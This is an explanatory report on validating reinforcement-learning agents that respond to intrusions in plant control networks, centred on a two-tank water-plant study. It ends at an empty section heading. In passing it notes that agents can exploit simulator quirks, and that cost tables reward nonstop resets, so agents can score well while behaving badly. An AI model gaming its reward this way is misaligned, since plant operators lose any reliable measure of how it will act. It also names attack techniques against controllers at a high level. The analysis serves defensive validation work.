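# Validating incident-response strategies learned in simulation before they act on industrial control systems

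## What a response agent does in a plant network, and why it is trained in simulation

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the turbines of a power station, or the machines on an assembly line. When an intruder gets into such a network, somebody has to decide which machines to cut off, which to reboot, and which to leave running because the plant depends on them. Today people make most of those decisions. Researchers are building software agents that could propose them or carry them out, often with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over a very large number of simulated attacks. Validating such an agent means finding out, before anyone connects it to equipment, whether what it learned in simulation holds in the real plant and whether its own actions could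 do damage.

### How an industrial network is layered

The basic unit of a plant is the control loop, which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, the set point, and calculates a correction, which an actuator (a valve, breaker or motor) applies. Loops run continuously, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. Operators watch the process and change set points through a human-machine interface (HMI), while engineers write the PLC's program and load it from an engineering workstation. Where equipment is far apart, as in a pipeline or a power grid, a supervisory control and data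 acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from the field sites at a control centre and sends commands back.

Field equipment can often keep running without the control centre. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and damaged their remote terminal units, the controllers that link a site to its grid operator. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team.

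Many plants group their machines into levels using the Purdue model, which runs from the sensors and actuators at level 0 up to the business network at levels 4 and 5. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) uses a simplified version with four layers. Office computers sit in the enterprise layer, HMIs and engineering workstations in the supervisory layer, PLCs in the control layer, and the process itself in the physical layer. Firewalls should permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that an office computer cannot connect directly to a PLC.

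An intruder who starts in the office therefore has to move down through the network's layers. In Le and Stadler's scenario, the intruder scans the supervisory layer from an office machine, breaks into an HMI or a workstation, studies how it communicates with the PLCs, and then uses it to tamper with the process. The intruder may not need to break into the PLC, because it already accepts commands from the hijacked machine. CERT Polska traced the upper part of such a route at a large Polish heat and power plant. In the spring of 2025, an intruder got past the perimeter firewall to a jump host, a machine through which staff reach internal systems, and then reached the domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. From there the intruder opened the file systems of other machines, most of which had "scada" in their names.

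On the day of the wind farm attacks, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people also lost part of its process. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attacker bypassed the office network, moving from a wind farm's cellular router through a private mobile network to a controller inside the plant that still had its factory password. After about a week of reconnaissance, the attacker connected to three Siemens PLCs on the 29th, and plant staff found them switched to STOP and locked with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backup, and customers never lost heat. Such attempts are now frequent. Abdullahi (2026), in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*, reports a US government count for July 2026 and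 says some operations were disrupted.

### Response as a choice among costly actions

Once there are signs of an intrusion, the defender can wait, isolate, reset or restore. Waiting keeps the plant running and yields more evidence, but gives the intruder time. Isolating a machine cuts its connections, usually with a firewall rule. If the machine is an HMI, this shuts out the intruder but also removes the operators' view of the process. A reset, as Le and Stadler use the term, reboots a machine and gives it new credentials and a new network address, which every device that communicates with it then needs. Restoring returns a machine to a known good copy of its software, which takes it out of service for longer than a reset does.

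These measures are routine in an office, but NIST warns that rebooting a component in a plant is usually not acceptable, since many processes run without a break and engineers schedule outages days or weeks ahead. CERT Polska found that the factory reset in the Polish recovery shortened the outage but also erased the controllers' logs, which Siemens could not recover. The staff also began their repairs at about 7:30 in the morning, while the attacker was active in the network until about 10:10, so the attacker could presumably still reach the controllers they were rebuilding.

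Plants prepare for such decisions with playbooks, written procedures that set out who does what in each type of incident. NIST advises including an incident commander, operations managers, safety staff, on-call OT and IT personnel and the equipment vendors in the plan, and sorting incidents into classes such as accidents by authorised staff, targeted attacks and untargeted attacks. Incidents can be hard to classify. Management at the smaller Polish plant at first attributed the shutdown to a mistake by contractors who were doing maintenance that day.

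Some response is already automated, mostly through fixed rules that experts write for firewalls and network switches. Automation can work very well on office-type computers. At the large Polish plant, for example, security software detected and blocked data-wiping malware. NIST is more cautious about automation closer to the physical process. It asks plants to consider how an automatic intrusion-prevention system might affect their OT before they install one, and suggests placing it at the boundary with the business network.

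The argument for going further rests on time and staffing. Many OT sites are remote and have no permanent crew, and slow recovery hurts people. When attackers hit a heating company in the Ukrainian city of Lviv in January 2024, remediation took almost two days in sub-zero weather, according to the security firm Dragos. But an unnecessary reset of a PLC may cause the very outage the attacker wanted. Learned strategies are attractive because they might weigh the chance of a false alarm against the harm an interruption would do at that moment, which a rule that fires on every suspicious scan cannot do. However, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that nobody was using such agents in practice, and that little work had examined whether their actions would succeed in real cyber defence.

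### The task in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats the defence of a plant as a sequence of steps. The state is the true situation at a given step, namely how far the intruder has got on each machine and whether the process is running properly. The agent receives an observation, such as counts of network packets or a list of alerts, and picks an action, such as resetting one workstation. It then incurs a cost or, under the opposite convention, earns a reward. An episode is one complete run from a clean network to a fixed end, after which the system resets. The agent's response strategy, or policy, is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the strategy to reduce the total cost.

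The defender has to choose actions without seeing the state. A burst of traffic to a workstation may come from an intruder or from a contractor with a laptop. The usual model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. A POMDP specifies how states follow one another, the penalty for each action, and an observation model, which gives the probability of each measurement in each state.

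With these pieces the agent can maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. At every step it adjusts its belief for the attack's likely progress and its own last action, then gives more weight to the states in which the new measurement would be common. Suppose the agent believes there is a 10% chance that a workstation is compromised, and then sees a traffic burst. If its observation model says such bursts occur in 60% of steps on a compromised workstation and 5% of steps on a healthy one, its belief rises to 57%. But if maintenance work at the real plant causes these bursts in 30% of steps on healthy workstations, the correct figure is only 18%. An agent that resets a workstation once its belief reaches 50% would then interrupt the plant because its observation model has the wrong rate.

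What the agent should minimise is the expected cumulative cost over the whole episode:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} C_t\right]$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 < \gamma \le 1$) sets how much later costs count; at 1 they count in full. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random events, such as whether a break-in succeeds.

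Adding up rewards over time can change which action is best. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives as typical values a penalty of 2 when a host is compromised, a penalty of 1 for restoring it, and a bonus of 0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose a host has a 30% chance of being compromised, and the penalty for compromise applies at every step. Over one step, waiting is better, with an average score of −0.5 against −1 for restoring. Over ten steps without discounting, restoring at once is better, scoring −0.1 against −5 for waiting throughout, provided the intruder does not come back. These results depend on the chosen values, and a restoration penalty that is fair for an office server may be unreasonable for the workstation that supervises a boiler.

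### Why the learning happens away from the plant

According to Oesch and colleagues, the training algorithms need thousands to millions of rounds, each starting from a known state and played to the end. On a live plant, developers would have to attack running equipment and restore it every round. The agent would also make its mistakes there, because it learns which resets are harmful by trying them. Developers therefore train agents on substitutes for the plant, which differ in how much of the real system they contain.

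| Environment | What is real in it | Speed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nothing; a program computes the effects of attack and defence from a model | Thousands of episodes an hour | No physical harm, but the strategy inherits the model's errors |
| Emulator or cyber range | Software and network traffic, on virtual machines or containers; the physical process is usually simulated | Close to real time | No harm to a plant if the range is sealed off |
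| Testbed | Controllers or other plant hardware, on a small scale | Real time, plus the work of resetting equipment | Damage to the test equipment, injury to people beside it |
| Live system | Everything, including users and production | Real time, with no way to rerun an event | Outage, damaged equipment, danger to people |

On Le and Stadler's emulator of a model plant with two water tanks, one step takes 30 seconds, so 20 episodes of 100 steps take about 17 hours. A training run uses 50,000 episodes, which would take nearly five years at that pace. In their simulator, training converged in about an hour on a laptop-class processor.

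Training in simulation is fast, but it introduces the sim-to-real gap, the differences between the training environment and the real system that make a strategy perform differently once transferred. An agent can learn to exploit a quirk of the simulator as readily as a weakness of the attacker. Hicks and colleagues warn that such an agent may score very well in training but behave unpredictably on a real network.

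### What a validator has to establish

Validation begins with checking whether the developers stated the problem correctly. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, recommend that developers write down the network, the operating requirements, the assets to protect, the assumed attacker and the defender's powers before they build anything. If developers had specified only the office network as a way into the Polish heat plant, they would have trained an agent against the wrong intruder, and no later test built on the same specification would have revealed the mistake.

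The validator next checks whether the simulator's measurements resemble the plant's and whether a simulated reset has the same consequences as a real one. If both hold, the validator can test the strategy against attackers and network conditions that were absent from its training. Oesch and colleagues note that many reinforcement-learning agents are tested in the same environment where they were trained, which doesn't show how they would handle unfamiliar conditions.

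An agent with an excellent average score over many episodes can still do harm if it triggers a single reset when the process can least tolerate one. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their model does not yet include operational safety.

Finally, someone must have the authority and the means to stop the agent before its next action takes effect. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. A plant that relies on it must name a person for every hour the agent may act. On 29 December, the attacker's activity in the Polish plant began at about 5:30 in the morning, two hours before the staff started their repairs.

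## A worked case: learning to defend a small water-tank plant

Le and Stadler, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, did most of the work that a validator has to examine for one small plant. They wrote down a model, measured traffic on an emulated copy of the plant, trained agents in a simulator and then tested them on the emulator. The plant is much simpler than a real waterworks, so a reader can check many of the numbers by hand. Their code is public.

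### The plant, the intruder and the agent's options

The plant has two water tanks, each with its own PLC. Three supervisory hosts (two HMIs and an engineering workstation) sit above the PLCs, and any of them can control both tanks.

The model records how far the intruder has got on each supervisory host. All three hosts start *undiscovered*. A scan of the network makes them *discovered*, and a closer probe of one host makes that host *scanned*. A successful break-in makes it *exploited*. Once the intruder has worked out how the host controls the PLCs, the host is *inspected*, and only then can the intruder use it to tamper with a tank. A tank process is either working or corrupted. The intruder takes one action per 30-second step, so getting from a clean network to a corrupted tank takes at least five steps, or two and a half minutes.

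At each step the agent picks one of seven actions. It can wait, reset one of the three hosts, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything at once. In the model, a reset always succeeds by the next step, returning a host to its undiscovered state or a process to its working state. The agent cannot isolate a machine or restore one from backup.

The state also includes the intruder's latest action, because that action shapes the traffic the agent measures. On the host side the action can have five targets (none, one of the three hosts, or the whole supervisory network), and on the process side three (none, or one of the tanks), which gives 15 combinations. The number of states is then

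$$5^3 \times 2^2 \times 15 = 7{,}500$$

With seven possible actions in each state, Le and Stadler count 52,500 state-action pairs. This total includes some impossible cases, because under their rules the intruder can tamper with a tank only through a particular host. Excluding those cases leaves 11 combinations, 5,500 states and 38,500 pairs.

At each step, the agent observes only six packet counts: one for all traffic between the subnets, one for each supervisory host's traffic with the office network, and one for each PLC's traffic with the supervisory network. The counts don't show what the packets contain, so an operator's command and an intruder's command look the same if they take the same number of packets.

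### What the cost table rewards

The agent's goal is to keep the total cost over 100 steps as low as possible. Le and Stadler chose the costs themselves.

| Situation or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Host undiscovered or discovered | 0 |
| Host scanned | 0.2 per step |
| Host exploited | 1.5 per step |
| Host inspected | 3.5 per step |
| Tank process corrupted | 10 per step |
| Reset of one host | 2 each time |
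| Reset of one tank process | 3 each time |
| Reset of everything (three hosts, two processes) | 12 each time |

A simple way to use these costs is the threshold rule, which serves as a baseline in the study. For each host, the rule multiplies the cost of every state by the agent's belief in that state and adds up the results. Suppose the belief for the workstation is 0.5 inspected, 0.3 exploited and 0.2 scanned:

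$$0.5 \times 3.5 + 0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 2.24$$

Resetting the workstation carries a penalty of 2, so the rule resets it unless a tank's score is above that tank's threshold. The rule checks the tanks first, and in that case it resets the tank instead. With a penalty of 3 for resetting a tank and 10 for a corrupted tank, this happens once the belief that the tank is corrupted passes 30%.

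The rule compares a one-time penalty with the penalty for a single step, so an agent following it tends to wait too long. If the agent were certain that the intruder had broken into the workstation but had not yet inspected it, the score would be 1.5 and the agent would do nothing, although waiting two more steps would add a penalty of at least 3. A learned strategy that looks further ahead should beat this baseline fairly easily.

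Two cruder baselines can be calculated from the same table, but the study includes neither. One is to take no defensive action. An intruder who breaks in at the first attempt and corrupts both tanks through one host would then run up a cost of about 2,200 in 100 steps. The other is to reset the three hosts in rotation, one per step, without looking at any traffic. Each host then returns to undiscovered every third step, the intruder never gets further than scanning one, and the total cost is between 200 and 220.

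No plant operator would accept a supervisory machine that reboots every 30 seconds around the clock, yet the cost table makes this look worthwhile. A validator should therefore check both a trained agent's score and how often it resets machines. Le and Stadler report total costs but not the number of resets.

### Measuring the traffic

The simulator must produce plausible packet counts to train a useful agent. Le and Stadler took their counts from an emulator in which every component, including the tanks, runs in its own software container. The PLCs run OpenPLC, an open-source controller program, and the devices exchange commands over Modbus TCP, a common industrial protocol. A monitoring point on the virtual switch counts the packets.

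The attacks on the emulator run real commands against real software. The attacker program gets into an HMI by guessing web passwords or injecting database commands, and into the workstation by guessing remote-login passwords or exploiting SambaCry, a 2017 flaw in file-sharing software. It tampers with a tank by changing settings through the HMI's web page, sending Modbus commands, or uploading a new PLC program. The researchers varied ports, payload sizes and other details so that the same action would not always leave the same trace. Background traffic comes from simulated office users, HMIs polling the PLCs, and engineering work. Non-periodic events arrive at random, independent times, whereas maintenance in a real plant is likely to come in bunches.

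They ran the emulator for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, almost 14 days, and recorded the six counts in each period. For comparison, two earlier papers from the same group studied office-type networks. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023) used 10,000 such periods to estimate alert patterns for 64 machines, and *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) used about 100,000 measurements for a single alert distribution.

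A full observation model would have to cover all 52,500 pairs of state and action. At about 2,000 measurements per pair, that would require 105 million periods, which the emulator would take roughly a century to produce. Le and Stadler instead estimated how the counts vary with the intruder's current action alone. With 11 possible actions, 40,000 periods provide about 3,600 per action, if the actions are equally common.

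This shortcut discards information. When the intruder pauses, a hijacked workstation produces the same simulated traffic as a clean one, and a corrupted tank produces the same traffic as a working one. In a real network, malware that regularly contacts its operator would produce detectable traffic, but the agent can't learn to recognize that traffic because the simulation leaves it out.

The simulated counts also do not depend on what the agent has just done. On the emulator, the HMIs and the workstation have to reconnect to a PLC at its new address after a reset. This may well change the counts right after the reset, and an agent trained without this effect could mistake it for an attack and reset again. The study does not report whether this happened. A validator could find out by running the emulator with no intruder and checking whether one reset tends to lead to another.

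### Turning packet counts into a belief

A single set of counts says little, so the agent has to combine many weak clues over time. The exact rule for updating the belief $b$ is

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{1}{\eta}\, Z(o_{t+1} \mid s', d_t) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, d_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum is the prediction. In it, the transition model $T$ gives the probability of moving from each earlier state $s$ to $s'$ after the agent's action $d_t$. The observation model $Z$ is applied to the new counts $o_{t+1}$, and $\eta$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. $T$ has to include the intruder's strategy because the next state depends on what the intruder does.

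An exact belief update runs through every pair of states, about 56 million in all, which Le and Stadler call infeasible. A laptop could probably manage a single update, particularly as most pairs have a probability of zero, but a training run needs five million updates. For validation, the problem is small enough that one could compute the exact belief for a sample of episodes and measure how far the approximation strays from it.

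Their approximation is a particle filter. It replaces the full distribution with a set of guesses, called particles, each of which is one complete possible state of the plant. The study uses 500. The standard procedure, which Thrun (2013), in *Particle Filters in Robotics*, describes for robots that have to work out where they are, looks like this when applied to the plant:

1. At the start of an episode all 500 particles are identical, with every host undiscovered and both tanks working.
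2. At each step the filter moves every particle forward. It applies the agent's last action, adds the action that the assumed intruder would take in that state, and draws at random whether a break-in succeeds.
3. It gives each particle a weight, which is the probability of the new packet counts if that particle were true.
4. It draws 500 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. The same particle can come up several times.
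5. The share of particles in a given state is the belief in that state.

Suppose the intruder has just attacked the workstation in 100 of the particles and has done nothing in the other 400. If the new counts have a probability of 4% during such an attack and 0.5% otherwise, the two groups have total weights of 4 and 2, so about 333 of the 500 particles contain the attack after the draw. Without the draw, most particles would soon have negligible weight, and the computation spent on them would be wasted, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

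*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) used an earlier, cruder version of the method on CAGE-2, a public benchmark in which an agent defends a simulated office network of 11 hosts. Its filter kept a particle only if the particle's simulated observation matched the real one exactly. This is workable when each host can show only six different signals, but exact matches would be very rare with packet counts, which can take hundreds of values.

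The agent in the water-tank study receives only a summary of the 500 particles. For each host, each tank and the intruder's last action, it receives the share of particles in each possible condition, which makes 34 numbers by the count above. This summary loses the links between components. If the intruder is certainly on exactly one of the two HMIs but the filter cannot tell which, the agent receives a 50% chance of compromise for each. It would receive the same numbers if the two break-ins were independent, but there would then be a 25% chance that both HMIs were clean and a 25% chance that both were compromised.

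### Learning the strategy

The strategy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. It takes the 34 numbers and returns a probability for each of the seven actions. Le and Stadler trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed at OpenAI and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

Each round of training begins with a batch of 100 simulated episodes run under the current strategy. For every decision in the batch, the algorithm estimates an advantage $A_t$, which is how much better things went afterwards than expected from that situation. The expected outcome comes from a separate estimate that training improves along with the strategy. The algorithm changes the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then discards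 the batch and runs new episodes.

PPO's particular contribution is a cap on how far one batch can push the strategy. The algorithm maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $r_t$ is the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and the study sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If the agent had a 10% probability of resetting the workstation and the reset turned out well, the algorithm gains nothing by raising the probability above 12% on the strength of that batch. If the reset turned out badly, it gains nothing by going below 8%.

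A batch of episodes is a noisy sample, so without the cap one lucky run could distort the whole strategy. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random strategy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the cap at 0.2 and −0.39 with no cap, which is worse than acting at random.

The stated goal counts every step equally, but training uses a discount factor of 0.99, so an outcome 100 steps ahead gets only about 37% of its full weight. The effect is probably modest in episodes this short, but it would matter more with an intruder who waits for days.

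A training run has 500 rounds of 100 episodes. At 50 minutes per episode, these 50,000 episodes would take about 4.75 years on the emulator. They take roughly an hour in the simulator, which only has to look up a transition, draw six packet counts and add up the costs at each step. Le and Stadler made four runs per method with different random seeds to check that a good result was not a fluke. For each method, doing these runs one after the other on the emulator would have taken 19 years.

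### What the belief is worth

The study compares the belief-based agent with two agents that have no belief. One receives only the latest set of six packet counts, and the other receives the latest four sets, which cover two minutes. A third comparison agent sees the full state and the intruder's actions, which no real defender could. Its cost is a rough estimate of the best the others could achieve.

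In simulation, the belief-based agent learned faster than the two agents without a belief and reached lower costs against all three types of intruder. It came close to the agent with full sight and did better than the threshold rule throughout. However, Le and Stadler plot the natural logarithm of the cost, so a gap that looks small can be substantial. A difference of 0.2 means a cost 22% higher.

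More surprisingly, the agent with four sets of counts tended to do worse than the agent with one. Le and Stadler suggest that the extra history adds too little information to help. Four sets also give the agent 24 inputs instead of six, which makes the strategy harder to learn. Even then, the window covers only two minutes, so it doesn't show that an intruder broke into a host ten minutes ago if the intruder has been quiet since. The study tested no window longer than these four steps. The input also leaves out the agent's own past actions, so the agent cannot account for having reset the same machine a minute ago.

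In theory, a belief should do better than any window. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) calls it "essentially a lossless compression" of everything the defender has observed so far, which is true when the belief is exact and the model is correct. The comparison is uneven, however, because the belief-based agent uses a model of the intruder's strategy while it runs, whereas the other two have only what they learned in training. Part of its lead may therefore come from better information about the intruder.

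### From the simulator to the emulator

Le and Stadler then ran the trained strategies on the emulator, where real software responded to the attacks and the packet counts came from real traffic. Each strategy faced each of three attackers for 20 episodes. The *opportunistic* attacker takes the shortest path to a tank. The *explorative* attacker scans, breaks into and inspects what it can before interfering with the process. The *adaptive* attacker avoids components that the agent has recently reset and looks for another way in. Testing one agent against one attacker took about 17 hours, so the trials of the three agents without full sight add up to more than six days of running time.

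The agents ranked the same on the emulator as in the simulator. The belief-based agent had lower costs than the other two against every attacker, and its costs stayed close to those of the agent with full sight. It performed worse than it had in simulation, as Le and Stadler had expected. They show the drop in box plots but do not trace it to a cause. The drop could come from the simplified observation model, from actions that overlap or take effect late on the emulator, or from the particle filter, and each would need a different fix.

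The result is encouraging because many studies in this field test strategies only in simulation. But the simulator is based on measurements from the emulator, so the trials test only whether a strategy transfers from a model to the system it describes. A real plant would differ from both. Twenty episodes can also easily miss rare failures. If a strategy caused a serious disruption in 5% of episodes on average, a set of 20 would contain no such disruption 36% of the time.

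Unfortunately, the emulator trials did not include the threshold rule, which also works from a belief and needs no training. If its performance dropped less than the learned strategy's in the move to the emulator, a plant might sensibly prefer it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, an article on the study for the news site Help Net Security, points out that belief tracking is useful even without a learning agent. A console could show operators the probability that an intruder has taken over each host and leave the decision to them.

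### The attacker model inside the belief

In its second step, the particle filter uses a model of the attacker's behavior to choose an intruder action for each particle. Pogorelec identifies this as a limitation of the results. The agent that comes closest to full observability relies on a description of the adversary it is defending against, which a real plant does not have.

In Le and Stadler's model, the current state determines the intruder's action, so the filter considers only what the assumed intruder would do in each state. If the real intruder does something else, there may be no particle that represents it, and the draw in step four can only copy existing particles. The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant differed from the model in two ways. The attacker had already explored for about a week, whereas the filter starts with a probability of one that the network is clean. The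 attacker then connected to the PLCs directly from a router, whereas the model allows tampering only through an inspected supervisory host. A filter built like this one would have had no particle for that attack, but it would still have returned a belief, possibly a confident one.

Thrun describes the same difficulty in robotics as the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone moves a robot after its filter has settled on a position. Moving the old particles forward does not help, because none of them is near the new place. A common remedy is to draw some particles from the latest measurement, regardless of the filter's earlier estimate. Another is to deliberately make the model more uncertain. For a plant, this could mean letting every particle's intruder occasionally take an unexpected action. The agent would lose some accuracy against familiar attackers but might notice unfamiliar ones.

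*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with hidden states, describes the more systematic option of treating the unknown parts of the model as hidden variables too. Each particle could then carry its own type of attacker, and the traffic would gradually show which type fits. The belief becomes larger and harder to compute, and the true attacker still has to resemble one of the types. According to the same paper, none of the guarantees hold when the model is plainly wrong. Kim Hammar, who developed the approach of computing a strategy in a model and then testing it on an emulator, argues in his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), that a perfect model is unrealistic because defenders often have incorrect prior knowledge about both their infrastructure and their opponent.

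Le and Stadler report no test of a strategy against an attacker it was not trained on. The three attackers on the emulator are the same three used in training. Le and Stadler do not make clear whether they trained one strategy against all three attackers or a separate strategy against each. The learning curves are separate for each attacker, and in their 2025 study they trained a separate strategy for each. If they did the same here, the missing test would be easy to run, because the strategy and filter prepared for the explorative attacker could be used against the opportunistic one. Even a test against the adaptive attacker would not be very demanding, because that attacker follows a fixed rule and does not learn from the agent's habits.

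### A single plant without a water level

Le and Stadler state that their model is valid for this use case, configuration and set of attacks, and that they did not study how well it generalises. Even a fairly small change would matter. Adding a fourth supervisory host would raise the number of states, by their way of counting, from 7,500 to 45,000 and the agent's input from 34 numbers to 42. The old network could not accept the new input, so the plant would need new traffic measurements and a new training run. A software update that changes how often the HMIs poll the PLCs would be more dangerous, because the agent would keep running with an observation model that no longer fits.

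The model also simplifies timing. Attacker and defender act simultaneously, and every action takes effect immediately. In a real plant, a machine may take minutes to come back after a reset, and the intruder can meanwhile continue elsewhere. Le and Stadler acknowledge this and explain that modelling time more realistically would make training more resource-intensive.

They leave operational safety and trials on an industrial testbed to future work. Adding a penalty to the cost table would not be enough to address safety, because the model's state records only whether each tank is working or corrupted, not its water level. Resetting a tank's controller costs 3 whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow, so the agent cannot learn to wait for a safer moment, however long it trains.

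## Choosing attackers, rewards and training methods

Before training began, Le and Stadler chose to leave out the water level. Developers also decide at this stage which attackers the agent faces, what it is rewarded for, which training aids it gets and what kind of environment it trains in. A bad choice on any of these can produce an agent that scores very well but has a serious weakness.

### Scripted attackers

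The simplest opponent is a fixed script. CAGE-2, the simulated office network that Le and Stadler used in 2025, includes two. BLine takes the shortest route to an operational server and disrupts its service, while Meander takes over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. Hicks and colleagues consider such scripts useful early in development, because faults in the environment are easier to find when the opponent always behaves the same way. They also warn that strategies trained only on fixed opponents are likely to fail elsewhere.

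Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) tested that warning in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* by training a new attacker against the agent that won the CAGE-2 competition. They scored each attacker by the share of steps in which it disrupted the operational server. Across 1,000 episodes each, both scripted attackers scored 0. The trained attacker scored 0.66, although it had no actions that the scripts lacked. The winning agent consists of one strategy per script and a rule for choosing between them, which probably explains why it did so badly against a third kind of attacker.

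A second defender, KEEP, also held the trained attacker's success to 0, but only while the attacker was limited to the original actions. Potteiger and colleagues then added a stealthier exploit, which the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%, and the attacker's success rose to 0.71. Retraining KEEP on a mixture of the trained attacker and the two scripts reduced this to 0.08. KEEP's score against BLine fell from −14.9 to −24.9, a small loss compared with the improvement from −757.5 to −55.2 against the trained attacker. However, the retrained defender faced the same attacker it had practised on, and Potteiger and colleagues report no second round in which a new attacker looks for weaknesses in it.

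A failed attack is weak evidence of a strong defence if the attacker was badly trained. Against the competition winner, an attacker trained on the benchmark's standard reward scored only 0.03, while one rewarded for each stage of progress through the network scored 0.66. A developer who had tried only the standard reward might have concluded that the winner was nearly unbeatable.

Randomised scripts improve on fixed ones with little extra effort. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPMSRL, a simulator of the system that controls a ship's machinery. Its attackers range from "targeted" ones, which head straight for critical equipment, to "viral" ones, which spread to any neighbouring machine at random. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) adds variants to the few attackers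 built into CybORG, the simulator behind CAGE, including one that attacks the services ordinary users rely on. Such variety helps only with the kinds of variation the developer thought of. According to *PoolFlip* (2025), which cites earlier work, a strategy transfers best when new opponents fall within the range of those it trained against.

### Attackers that learn alongside the defender

In self-play, the attacker and the defender both learn, each by playing against the other. Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, tried this on a network of four components, one of them the attacker's own computer. The attacker can probe or attack a component, and the defender can strengthen one or improve its monitoring. If the attacker reaches the data it is after, it earns 1 and the defender loses 1; if the defender detects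 it first, the result is reversed. Training goes as follows:

1. Both sides start with random strategies.
2. They play a batch of games without changing those strategies.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the results to update both sides.
4. They play again with the new strategies, and the loop continues until neither side changes much.

Training an attacker and a defender against each other may never reach a stable solution. Reinforcement learning works best when the environment stays the same while the agent learns, but here the opponent is part of the environment and keeps changing. For example, a plant may have two identical HMIs and a defender that can watch only one closely. If the defender watches the first, the attacker learns to use the second. The defender then switches to the second, and the attacker goes back to the first. Each update helps against the current opponent,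 but the defender may be no better after a hundred rounds than after two. The stable solution is to choose an HMI at random each time, and a defender that always adapts to the latest attacker may not settle on it.

A defender that trains only against the newest attacker can overfit to it and lose its ability to stop older ones. In PoolFlip's experiments, training against one opponent after another gave weaker results against unfamiliar opponents. The usual remedy is to keep a pool of earlier opponents and draw from it during training. Hammar and Stadler did this and beat two baseline methods, but they still describe convergence as a challenge. A validator can check for cycling by playing the final defender against every saved attacker. Losses to attackers from early in training show that the defender no longer has an ability it had learned.

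*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) builds on a more systematic procedure, the double-oracle method. The method keeps a list of strategies for each side and calculates each side's best mixture of them. It then trains a new attacker against the defender's mixture and a new defender against the attacker's, adds both to the lists and repeats. If each new strategy were the best possible reply, the process would end in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. On a large network the best reply can't be computed exactly, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm has to approximate it. When a new attacker finds no weakness, the defender may therefore be sound, or the attacker's training may have failed.

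There is good evidence that self-play helps within a fixed set of rules. In *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition*, two fixed defences performed worse as the attacker kept updating its strategy, while the self-play defender improved. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) reports near-equilibrium strategies that performed almost as well on an emulator as in simulation. However, each side in that game decided only when to act, a much smaller problem than choosing which of several machines to reset.

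An equilibrium also covers only the actions and rewards that the developers specified. Potteiger and colleagues, for example, leave the penalty for restoring a machine out of the attacker's standard reward, so the attacker gains nothing by provoking unnecessary restores. In a plant, an intruder who can trigger resets at will can use them to stop production, so a training attacker should earn reward for finding this tactic.

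Hicks and colleagues suggest also using language models as attackers, because they may produce varied, goal-directed behaviour that nobody has to model in advance. However, they could be too slow to use throughout training. A training run like Le and Stadler's has five million steps, so at one second per decision a language-model attacker would need 58 days for its own moves alone. It is easier to use the model before training starts. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses a language model to design the rewards for agents with set characters, such as an aggressive or a stealthy attacker, and a conventional algorithm to train them. A developer could also use a live language model only in a few hundred test episodes.

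### What earns reward

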